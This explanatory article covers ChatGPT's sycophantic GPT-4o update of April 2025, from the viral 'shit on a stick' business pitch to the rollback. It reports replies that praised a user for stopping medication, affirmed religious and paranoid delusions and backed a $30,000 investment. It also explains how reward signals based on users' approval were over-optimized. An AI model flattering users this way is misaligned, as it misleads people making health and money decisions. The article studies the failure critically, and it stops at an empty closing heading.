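# The "Shit on a Stick" Business Idea and ChatGPT's Sycophantic Update of April 2025

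## The Reddit post and ChatGPT's answer

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. It answers users' messages with a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. In April 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and kept revising under the same name. Someone who used ChatGPT in March and again in late April could therefore get quite different answers without changing anything.

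OpenAI finished rolling out one of those revisions on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT praised nearly everything they typed. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users when it should correct or question them. Writers explaining the problem to outsiders repeatedly cited a conversation in which ChatGPT admired a plan to sell "shit on a stick".

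### The exchange

The conversation became public through a post on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. The poster wrote in the title that the new ChatGPT had just called their "literal 'shit on a stick' business idea" genius and had advised them to "drop $30K to make it real". The fullest record outside Reddit is on the blog of Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. His *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes three paragraphs of ChatGPT's reply and links to the prompt, which the poster had shared, but does not quote the prompt itself.

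The post was up by 30 April, the date of Willison's entry, but the entry doesn't give the post's own date or its number of votes or comments. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) called the post "widely circulated" and the business a gag, but also gave no figures. Neither account establishes whether the poster was joking, testing the model or serious, though a joke or a test seems much more likely.

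ChatGPT's reply mentioned "signature products" that the user had named, including "Personalized Piles", and the user's thinking on production, safety, marketing and positioning. The pitch was therefore probably a detailed proposal with a range of products, which gave ChatGPT plenty to praise.

### What the reply praised and what it left out

The reply began by calling the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "not just smart — it's genius". It said the idea captured a cultural mood of irony, rebellion, absurdism, eco-consciousness and other things. The user had no way to check this claim about fashion. The reply's three paragraphs don't mention a competitor, a price or a customer.

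ChatGPT then praised the user for having "clearly thought through every critical piece", including safety. This is probably the worst sentence in the reply, worse than the one with "genius" in it. People who show someone a plan usually want to know what they have missed, and ChatGPT's answer was that this user had missed nothing.

ChatGPT called "Personalized Piles" "pure genius" and "easily viral gold", though a product can go viral without many people buying it. It then borrowed an old idea from advertising, telling the user "you're not selling poop. You're selling a feeling". It described that feeling as a rude gesture at everything fake and claimed that people were "hungry for that right now". This was the passage's only statement about demand, and ChatGPT gave no evidence for it.

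The $30,000 figure does not appear in the paragraphs that Willison copied. It comes from the post's title and from VentureBeat, which reported that ChatGPT had suggested investing that much. Neither source makes clear whether the user or ChatGPT mentioned the figure first. Proposing the sum unprompted would go further than agreeing too easily with a user who asked about investing $30,000 in savings.

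A useful answer could have played along with the joke and still covered who would buy the product after the novelty wore off. It would also have covered what each stick cost to make, pack and post and, if the product was literally excrement, the health rules and whether any carrier would ship it. At a profit of $10 a stick, the owner would have to sell 3,000 to recover the $30,000, and a user who could not afford to lose that money ought to hear this before anything about the cultural moment. The obvious advice was to make fifty and see whether they sold.

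OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. Under OpenAI's own standard, when a user wants a critique of an idea, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" and avoid being "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

Novelty gag gifts do sell, and buyers pay for the joke, so the reply's line "you're selling a feeling" is defensible. If the prompt was playful, the model may have matched its tone. But playing along is risky when money is involved, because a chatbot has only the text to indicate whether the user is joking, and some people who submit bad business plans are serious.

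### What one screenshot can show

The screenshot is decent evidence that ChatGPT could produce such a reply at the time, but poor evidence of how often or why it did so.

Besides its training, ChatGPT's answers depend on its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation. Willison noted that GPT-4o's system prompt had included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", and chose to believe, since OpenAI had not denied it, that deleting this line was part of the fix. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, came close to confirming that the system prompt had played some part. In a post quoted in an earlier VentureBeat (2025) article, dated 28 April, McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had rolled out a first fix the night before. If the model was instructed to match the tone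 of a user pitching "Personalized Piles", some of its enthusiasm may have come from following that instruction. These accounts give no firm date for the Reddit post, so they don't show whether the exchange came before or after the first fix.

Another influence is memory, the ChatGPT feature that carries information from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. A person who had spent weeks trading jokes with ChatGPT might get a different reply than a stranger who typed the same words. Users can also write custom instructions, which are standing requests about tone or content that apply to all their chats. Researchers at Penn State and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that storing details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user during long conversations. It is unknown whether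 memory or custom instructions affected the reply in the Reddit post.

ChatGPT also chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce praise on one run and doubts on the next. Sharing the prompt was the most useful thing the poster did, because it let other people try it. A real test would have sent the prompt many times to both the new version and the previous one, from fresh accounts with memory switched off, and counted how often each version endorsed the investment. Outsiders can no longer run that test because the April version is gone.

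The screenshot alone doesn't show that the April update caused ChatGPT's praise, because ChatGPT might have praised the idea in March too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) pointed out that Reddit users had complained of a "praise bias" since the start of the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" rather than a single one.

Posts on Reddit may also be unrepresentative of ChatGPT's answers. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts made on the forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Excluding deleted and very short posts, that is about 125 a day, for a product that had some 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. Reddit's users lean young, male, white and educated, and Dai and colleagues call the forum's posters "only a highly-imperfect proxy" for everyone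 who uses ChatGPT. They also treat a post as a sign of what its writer found worth posting, and earlier research on social media links that choice to novelty and strong feeling. A sensible reply about postage and hygiene has neither, so ChatGPT may have given thousands of sensible replies that week that nobody posted.

### Other reports from the same days

The post did not stand alone, and that is the main reason to take it seriously.

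The report that worried people most was about medication. CNN (2025) described a user who said they had told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their "meds" and were going on a "spiritual awakening journey". ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you" and "I honor your journey". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* described a similar screenshot more cautiously, saying ChatGPT "appeared to" express pride in the decision.

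Some complaints also involved religious delusion. *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, listed some of the top-ranked Reddit posts of the previous twelve hours. In one title, the poster complained that GPT-4o thought they were "truly a prophet sent by God" after fewer than six messages. Georgetown Law quotes another user who talked to the model for an hour before it began "insisting that I am a divine messenger from God".

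Other cases were clearly experiments. One user invented a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to save from a runaway tram, and said they had sacrificed several animals to save a toaster. According to CNN, ChatGPT told them that this was "not 'wrong'" and was "just revealing". Josh Whiton, who goes by "AI philosopher", used deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English to ask ChatGPT what his IQ was. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145, above at least 98% of people.

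The most alarming ChatGPT reply quoted that week was to a prompt whose writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT wrote, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." On 28 April, VentureBeat presented this as an "example prompt" from @AISafetyMemes, an account that criticises AI companies. Three months later, Georgetown Law called it a "reported case" in which "a user claimed" these things, wording that would naturally lead readers to assume the user was a real patient. A staged prompt is still fair evidence of what the model would write to a real patient, but it doesn't show that one received this reply.

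Memory or odd custom instructions in a single account could explain a single reply, but they are a much weaker explanation for the other reports, a burst of similar complaints on different subjects from unconnected people. Those reports probably overrepresent sycophantic replies, though, because once the complaint had spread, people went looking for more examples, and those who got a sober answer had little to post.

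OpenAI's own statements are stronger evidence than screenshots, because the company could see its own data and had no reason to exaggerate the fault. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" to the effects. Putting $30,000 into the "shit on a stick" business would be impulsive by most people's standards. Neither statement gives a rate, so it is unknown how often ordinary users received such responses.

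### Why this example stuck

Many writers used the "shit on a stick" post as an example, although they also had reports about psychosis and medication to choose from. Willison named it as a favourite because the title "tells the whole story". Mike Caulfield, who studies how people judge information online, used it near the start of an article in The Atlantic, which Bownds (2025) excerpted in *AI is not your friend*. Wilkins put it in the second paragraph of *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society*, and Georgetown Law put it first in its list of what users had reported.

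The most likely explanation is that readers need no expertise to understand the example, and it has no victim. Anyone can see what is wrong with the stick idea and laugh at it. The medication reply requires readers to think about what the person was taking and why, and they may feel uneasy about sharing someone's possible breakdown. The dollar figure also helps, because it turns the flattery into advice to spend a specific sum.

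All these retellings go back to one conversation, so they count as a single observation. Caulfield and Wilkins both wrote "reportedly", which is about right. The example is also slightly misleading about the problem, because sycophancy this crude is easy to catch. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that called a mediocre business plan promising would do more harm over time, and users would be less likely to post screenshots of it.

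### The jar lids

About a month later, a second business idea spread on Reddit, which ChatGPT had reportedly rejected. Rahul M (2025) gives the user's name as Simon in *Man Shares Business Idea With ChatGPT*. Simon wanted to find people who had jars to fit other people's spare lids. He said the idea came from something he had mumbled in his sleep, which his wife repeated to him. When he wrote that he was going to quit his job to pursue it, ChatGPT told him not to. He added that he had already emailed his boss, and ChatGPT replied, "We can still roll this back," and urged him to ask for the job back.

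NDTV's *ChatGPT Talks Man Out Of Quitting Job For 'Awful' Business Idea* took the story at face value, though the man probably wasn't about to resign, since his plan began as sleep-talking. Others read it as a sign that OpenAI's repairs had worked, but it is one anecdote, open to all the same objections as the "shit on a stick" post. People were still drawn to post surprising answers, and by late May it was surprising for a chatbot to refuse to flatter.

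In *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*, Tangermann tried more bad ideas on ChatGPT. It called a service that peels other people's oranges "such a quirky and fun idea!" When told that the founder had quit a job for it, ChatGPT replied, "Wow, you went all in — respect!" It was more critical of a scheme in which people would post the coins from their piggy banks to a central office and share out the total. It warned that postage could cost more than the coins were worth and that pooling money might attract regulators. The stick idea should have received similar criticism. Tangermann compared the chatbot to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions.

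Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, ran a similar trial by giving GPT-4o worse and worse business ideas until it rejected one. This took about four tries, according to the thread *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*. These trials have tiny samples, but they test how the response changes with the idea, which a single screenshot cannot do.

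## How users' approval entered the model's training

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no consistent way of responding. Given a business pitch, it might just continue the pitch. Companies turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery to changes it had made at this stage.

### Post-training as OpenAI described it

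On 2 May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates its models. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. For an update, engineers often test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Engineers train the new model to imitate ideal responses, written by people or existing models, to a broad set of prompts. For a silly business pitch, the ideal response might be to enjoy the joke and then ask who would buy the product a second time.

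In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets a prompt without an ideal response and writes its own. The response receives scores for different qualities, called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If flattering responses score slightly higher across many prompts, the model will flatter more, even if no engineer asked for flattery.

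OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. A reply can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the result of training depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal. OpenAI said that choosing the signals was difficult and that each one "has its quirks".

### What changed in April

The April 25 update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

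OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It didn't say what the primary signal was, or how memory and fresher data could have weakened it. The natural test would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure the flattery in each version. OpenAI reported no such runs in its account.

Employees later gave a simpler explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former staff for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. The article reports that teams examined what went into the update and found that they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a signal can only be too heavy relative to the others, but it blames one factor, whereas OpenAI had blamed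 several.

It is also unclear whether this use of thumbs data was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first, shorter statement had described thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. The company may have used the ratings before in some other way, such as to choose examples for fine-tuning, which would be consistent with the word "additional".

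Users' approval had also reached GPT-4o's training by another route. People who worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred (Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of those choices, a method known inside the company as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and pick one. So the thumbs signal may help explain why ChatGPT's flattery jumped in late April, but it can't explain all the flattery that users had complained about before then.

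### Turning approval into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the model writes, and no user is present to give one. Companies therefore train a second model, a reward model, to predict how people would judge a reply. OpenAI has not published its formula for this or how it weights its signals. The standard formulas are public, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), which describes how Meta trains its social chatbots, gives both of the relevant ones.

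When a person has compared two replies and preferred A to B, the usual loss is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the conversation so far and r is the reward model's score for a reply. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the loss. If the reward model scores A one point above B, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the reward model more strongly.

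A thumb rates one reply with nothing beside it, so it needs another formula, the logistic loss:

loss = −[ s log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

Now y is the single reply, u is its score, and s is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not. Only one half of the formula applies to any given reply. After training, σ(u) estimates the chance that a user would approve of the reply. Meta's version sets s to 0 for every reply without a thumbs-up, including those nobody rated. A company could instead drop unrated replies and set s to 0 only for a thumbs-down.

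When a user compares two replies to the same prompt, the effects of the user's mood and the appeal of the subject largely cancel out. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply includes those effects. Someone trading jokes with ChatGPT may approve of nearly anything, and the reward model has to estimate from many unrelated conversations how much of the approval was for the reply.

At Meta, the main reward came from comparisons made by trained annotators. Models of users' behaviour had only an auxiliary role, because Nie and colleagues considered the behavioural data noisy even after heavy filtering. They also filtered the comparison pairs on differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer replies merely for their length or emojis. Flattery is harder to filter out because it has no feature that is as simple to count.

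In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in post-training, wrote that "it seems as if" OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and called this unusual but feasible. Lambert inferred this from OpenAI's wording. A later remark by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, fits the inference well. In an OpenAI podcast (2025), Chen spoke of a "very complicated mix of reward models" and said that OpenAI had trained the model to respond in ways that would elicit more thumbs-up. Chen added that such signals, "if balanced incorrectly", can make a model more sycophantic, but did not describe how the thumbs signal was built.

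### What a thumb leaves out

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a reply pleased the user when they read it. This is useful if the user can judge the reply immediately, such as when the code doesn't run or ChatGPT answered a different question. OpenAI reasonably observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Users often can't tell whether advice is good when they rate it. A person who put $30,000 into "shit on a stick" would learn whether the advice was right months later, long after their thumbs-up had entered the training data. Someone fond of the idea could also easily give a candid reply a thumbs-down. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in its first statement, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

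Probably few people rate replies, and those who do may be unusual. Lambert thought frustration explained the thumbs-down but wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs-up. He suspected that some approval goes to replies that are merely engaging.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is quoted by Lambert as saying it was "important and understudied" whether preferences come from the person who wrote the prompt or from somebody else, and that sycophancy probably results when one person does both. This was Schulman's judgement rather than a measured result. The person who thought of the name "Personalized Piles" has pride invested in it, unlike a stranger comparing two replies to the stick pitch. When users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between the paired answers that ChatGPT shows them, the person who wrote the prompt is always the one rating the reply. Strangers, however, don't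 know what the user needed and can mistake a fluent answer for a helpful one.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how changes that are harmless separately can produce flattery when combined. They are not estimates of the actual sizes of OpenAI's signals.

Suppose that ChatGPT could answer the business pitch candidly or with flattery. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.55 on thumbs. The flattering reply scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.75 on thumbs. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, each reply's total is:

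total = (1 − w) × primary + w × thumbs

The candid reply then leads by 0.3 − 0.5w. With no weight on thumbs, it leads by 0.3. The flattering reply scores higher only if w is above 0.6, which would give thumbs more weight than the primary signal. An engineer who set w at 0.4 would seem to have a comfortable margin.

Now suppose other changes in the same update raise the flattering reply's primary score from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap in primary scores shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the candid reply's overall lead becomes 0.1 − 0.3w, and the flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds one third.

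| Reply | Primary | Thumbs | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Flattering, before the other changes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering, after the other changes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

At w = 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.02, although neither reply's thumbs score has changed. It wins only when the thumbs signal and the other changes are combined. Either alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.10, so an engineer testing them separately would have found nothing wrong. This is the pattern OpenAI described when it said that each change had looked beneficial individually.

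The weight's effect also depends on the sizes of the gaps. The flattering reply scores higher when w / (1 − w) is larger than the primary gap divided by the thumbs gap, so a signal with a modest weight can still decide the outcome if the other signals give the replies nearly equal scores. Even a lead of 0.02 can matter, because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

OpenAI may have used "weakened" in a simpler sense. Adding any new signal to a weighted average reduces the share of the old ones, even if nothing else changes. OpenAI's account is consistent with either meaning.

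### Training too hard on the wrong score

Lambert thought the thumbs model had probably been too easy to over-optimize against. Over-optimization means training so hard on a stand-in score that the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for falls. In *Lecture 9* of a later course on post-training, Lambert explained this using a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then trained a chatbot to score well on the smaller ones alone. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, peaked and then fell. The fall came later and was gentler when the chatbot was trained against the larger of the small models.

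That experiment concerns the gap between a reward model and the people it imitates. Thumbs ratings involve a second gap, between what people approve of and what is good for them. A bigger reward model would narrow the first gap by predicting the ratings more accurately, but in the worked example flattery wins even if the model predicts every rating perfectly.

Lambert's stronger claim was that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one", meaning that the model improves on whichever score is easiest to raise. If so, that score was probably users' thumbs ratings, because praise is much easier to produce than a correct analysis of a market. Lambert described this in the lecture as "my intuition", and it need not always hold, because a difficult reward can outweigh an easy one if it is weighted heavily enough.

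### The system prompt and memory

Many people first suspected the system prompt. A user called @elder_plinius, known for getting chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, had obtained the versions from before and after OpenAI's first fix. Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The earlier version contained the line about matching the user's "vibe" and told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. The replacement told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

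Willison at first thought the prompt's "vibe" line explained the flattery. He later corrected his comparison of the prompts, noting that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction that predates the flattery can't by itself explain why the flattery began. It could still have made the flattery worse if the retrained model followed it more closely than the old one had, but nobody outside OpenAI could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the retraining. OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the prompt, but this doesn't show that the prompt caused it, since an instruction not to flatter may help whatever the cause.

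ChatGPT's memory is a more plausible contributor. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Lambert noted that this is hard to test because a company would have to invent users whose histories and standing instructions cover the whole range of normal use.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a different link. In posts reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves*, he recalled that when "we" first shipped memory, the plan was to let users see the profiles that the system had written about them. People reacted badly to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles, and "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) followed. On this account, the team trained the model to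 flatter because of how users reacted to their profiles, and switching memory off would not undo that training. Users probably do dislike such descriptions, but Parakhin had worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI, and OpenAI did not mention any of this in its own account.

### Accident or design

Some people thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke compared the flattery to subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. He argued that it was "largely deliberate", because flattery raises scores on sites like LM Arena and brings more users back.

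Lambert heard the same suspicion from respected colleagues and rejected it. He called the update "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". People who train models' behaviour at several companies had told him that they weren't thinking about keeping users hooked, and longer conversations cost OpenAI money. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in OpenAI's podcast that the company does not optimize for time spent. But he also said that it cares whether users are still coming back three months later, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. A chatbot could raise that rate by flattering people, without making their conversations longer.

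The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not plan to make the model flatter users. Its published rules forbade sycophancy, and it would probably not have begun withdrawing the update within three days if it had wanted this result. But OpenAI did choose to train on what users liked. According to the Journal's sources, some employees had warned earlier that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, and engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular. It is fair to call the flattery an accident, but too kind to say the same of the decision to keep giving users' approval so much influence.

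## Why OpenAI's checks passed the update, and how it was withdrawn

OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before release. It put new versions of GPT-4o through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, small A/B tests and "vibe checks", in which staff talked with the model. The April 25 update generally did well on the quantitative checks. Some of the staff who talked with it had doubts, but OpenAI released it.

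### What each check could detect

An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and scores its answers. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and used the scores to estimate how useful the model would be to the public. Such a test finds only the faults that someone has written prompts for. To catch the "shit on a stick" reply, OpenAI would have needed a set of bad plans from hopeful users and a grader that marked the model down for praising them. It had no launch test for sycophancy. The results of its behaviour tests "generally looked good", but it later concluded that the tests had not been broad or deep enough.

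OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, so the lack of a launch test for it is hard to excuse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and that Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

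Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. They checked whether the model refused to help someone cause harm, and a person with a bad business plan asks for nothing forbidden. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good. Such advice can hurt the users themselves. OpenAI did test answers to questions about suicide and health. It also measured deception and hallucination (stating invented facts), but mainly to track progress over time. It kept its most demanding tests, such as having outsiders attack the model to find weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new products. Since OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", HH probably got little of this more demanding testing.

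In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used ChatGPT. This was a poor way to detect flattery, because the update had been trained partly on a reward signal based on the same kind of thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a trial, whether by being useful or by flattering. The results were also aggregated, so a version that pleased most people slightly could still come out ahead even if it encouraged a few to stop taking their medication.

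The vibe check didn't have these weaknesses. Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well talked at length with each new model and could notice things that nobody had thought to test for. But they reported impressions, without a score or an agreed threshold, so they were easy to overrule.

### How HH won

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then tested those on users. The version that stood out came to be called HH inside the company. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

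Choosing the winner this way let users' approval influence the result a second time, after the thumbs signal in training. If the finished versions differed in how much they flattered users, this method would tend to select a more flattering one, even if OpenAI had never trained on the thumbs signal.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also ran a "vibe check" on HH. A member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The team thought the model did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The Times reported that OpenAI released HH anyway, giving performance metrics more weight than the vibe check.

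OpenAI had given a different account in May. It wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and others said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The two accounts may be compatible. Staff could have complained about sycophancy on Slack without using the word in their test reports, and OpenAI could have counted over-the-top validation as a matter of tone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel might have been part of those discussions. Alternatively, one account may be wrong. OpenAI had a reason to play down a warning it had overruled. The employees spoke to the Times months later, when they knew how the launch had gone, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Without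 seeing the messages, an outsider can't tell which account is more accurate.

On either account, OpenAI knew that testers were uneasy and launched because users had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Testers presumably have misgivings about many versions, and a company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. But OpenAI could have checked their concern by writing fifty prompts in which users described bad plans, then comparing HH's answers with those of the version already in use. This would have taken a few days at most, and ChatGPT could have kept running on the existing version in the meantime.

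### From rollout to rollback

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's long explanation. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduced Altman's post on the rollback's progress, and VentureBeat dated the short explanation to late on 29 April.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out HH. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes, and Altman announces it on X. |
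| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH. Late that night it changes the system prompt. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman reports that the rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow. OpenAI publishes a short explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a long explanation. |

OpenAI changed the instructions in the system prompt first because it could do this quickly, without retraining or replacing the model. Such edits have a more limited effect than changes in post-training, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document about safety testing published with that model. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it swapped the models.

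Most users may have gone on liking HH, as the A/B test had indicated, despite the complaints that weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attributed the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", one of whom had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and been told by ChatGPT that it "has potential". OpenAI didn't include the weekend's ratings in either explanation, so it is unclear whether they fell. If they didn't, OpenAI withdrew HH on the kind of judgement that it had declined to act on before the launch.

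The rollback restored GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released on 27 March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, so users didn't get exactly the ChatGPT they had used in early April.

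Some warnings came before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. GG came out only at the end of that month, so some of these people had probably been talking to an earlier version. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigations team was searching for things like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it depended heavily on users to report this kind of harm.

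### The two explanations

In its first statement, OpenAI gave one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback, and did not discuss how the update had passed its checks. It spent much of the statement on giving users more control, including a choice of default personalities, because "a single default can't capture every preference". This argument works well for jokes and emojis but poorly for telling someone to put $30,000 into "shit on a stick", which is bad advice in any tone. Willison called the statement "relatively thin".

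Three days later, OpenAI described its training process and its four kinds of check, and admitted that it had no sycophancy test and had overruled its testers. It also admitted that it had communicated badly, by not proactively announcing the update and by putting too little information in its release notes. The first admission is odd, given Altman's post on the day of the release. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" to make GPT-4o more proactive, but not the training on users' ratings. Willison was much happier with this explanation and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

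OpenAI's promises also changed between 29 April and 2 May. On 29 April, it promised to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, let more users try models before release, and revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". On 2 May, it focused on how it approves launches. Behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, would be able to block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI would also test for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgement of its hands-on testers, and in some cases add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early. It would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It did not repeat the promise about long-term satisfaction, which had come closest to addressing the cause it first named.

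Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025) that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so had not known that the model was disobeying the company's own goals. OpenAI had acknowledged six days earlier that it had not tested for sycophancy. Adler also asked what such a test would have shown and whether the restored model was any better. OpenAI's later system card only partly answered these questions, because it compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o and had no score for HH.

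Adler's larger fear was that preventing AI misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage". The April update is weak evidence that the problem is technically hard, since HH's flattery was obvious and OpenAI could have tested for it. It is better evidence for pessimism about companies, because OpenAI missed an easy case despite having the money, the staff and a written rule.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

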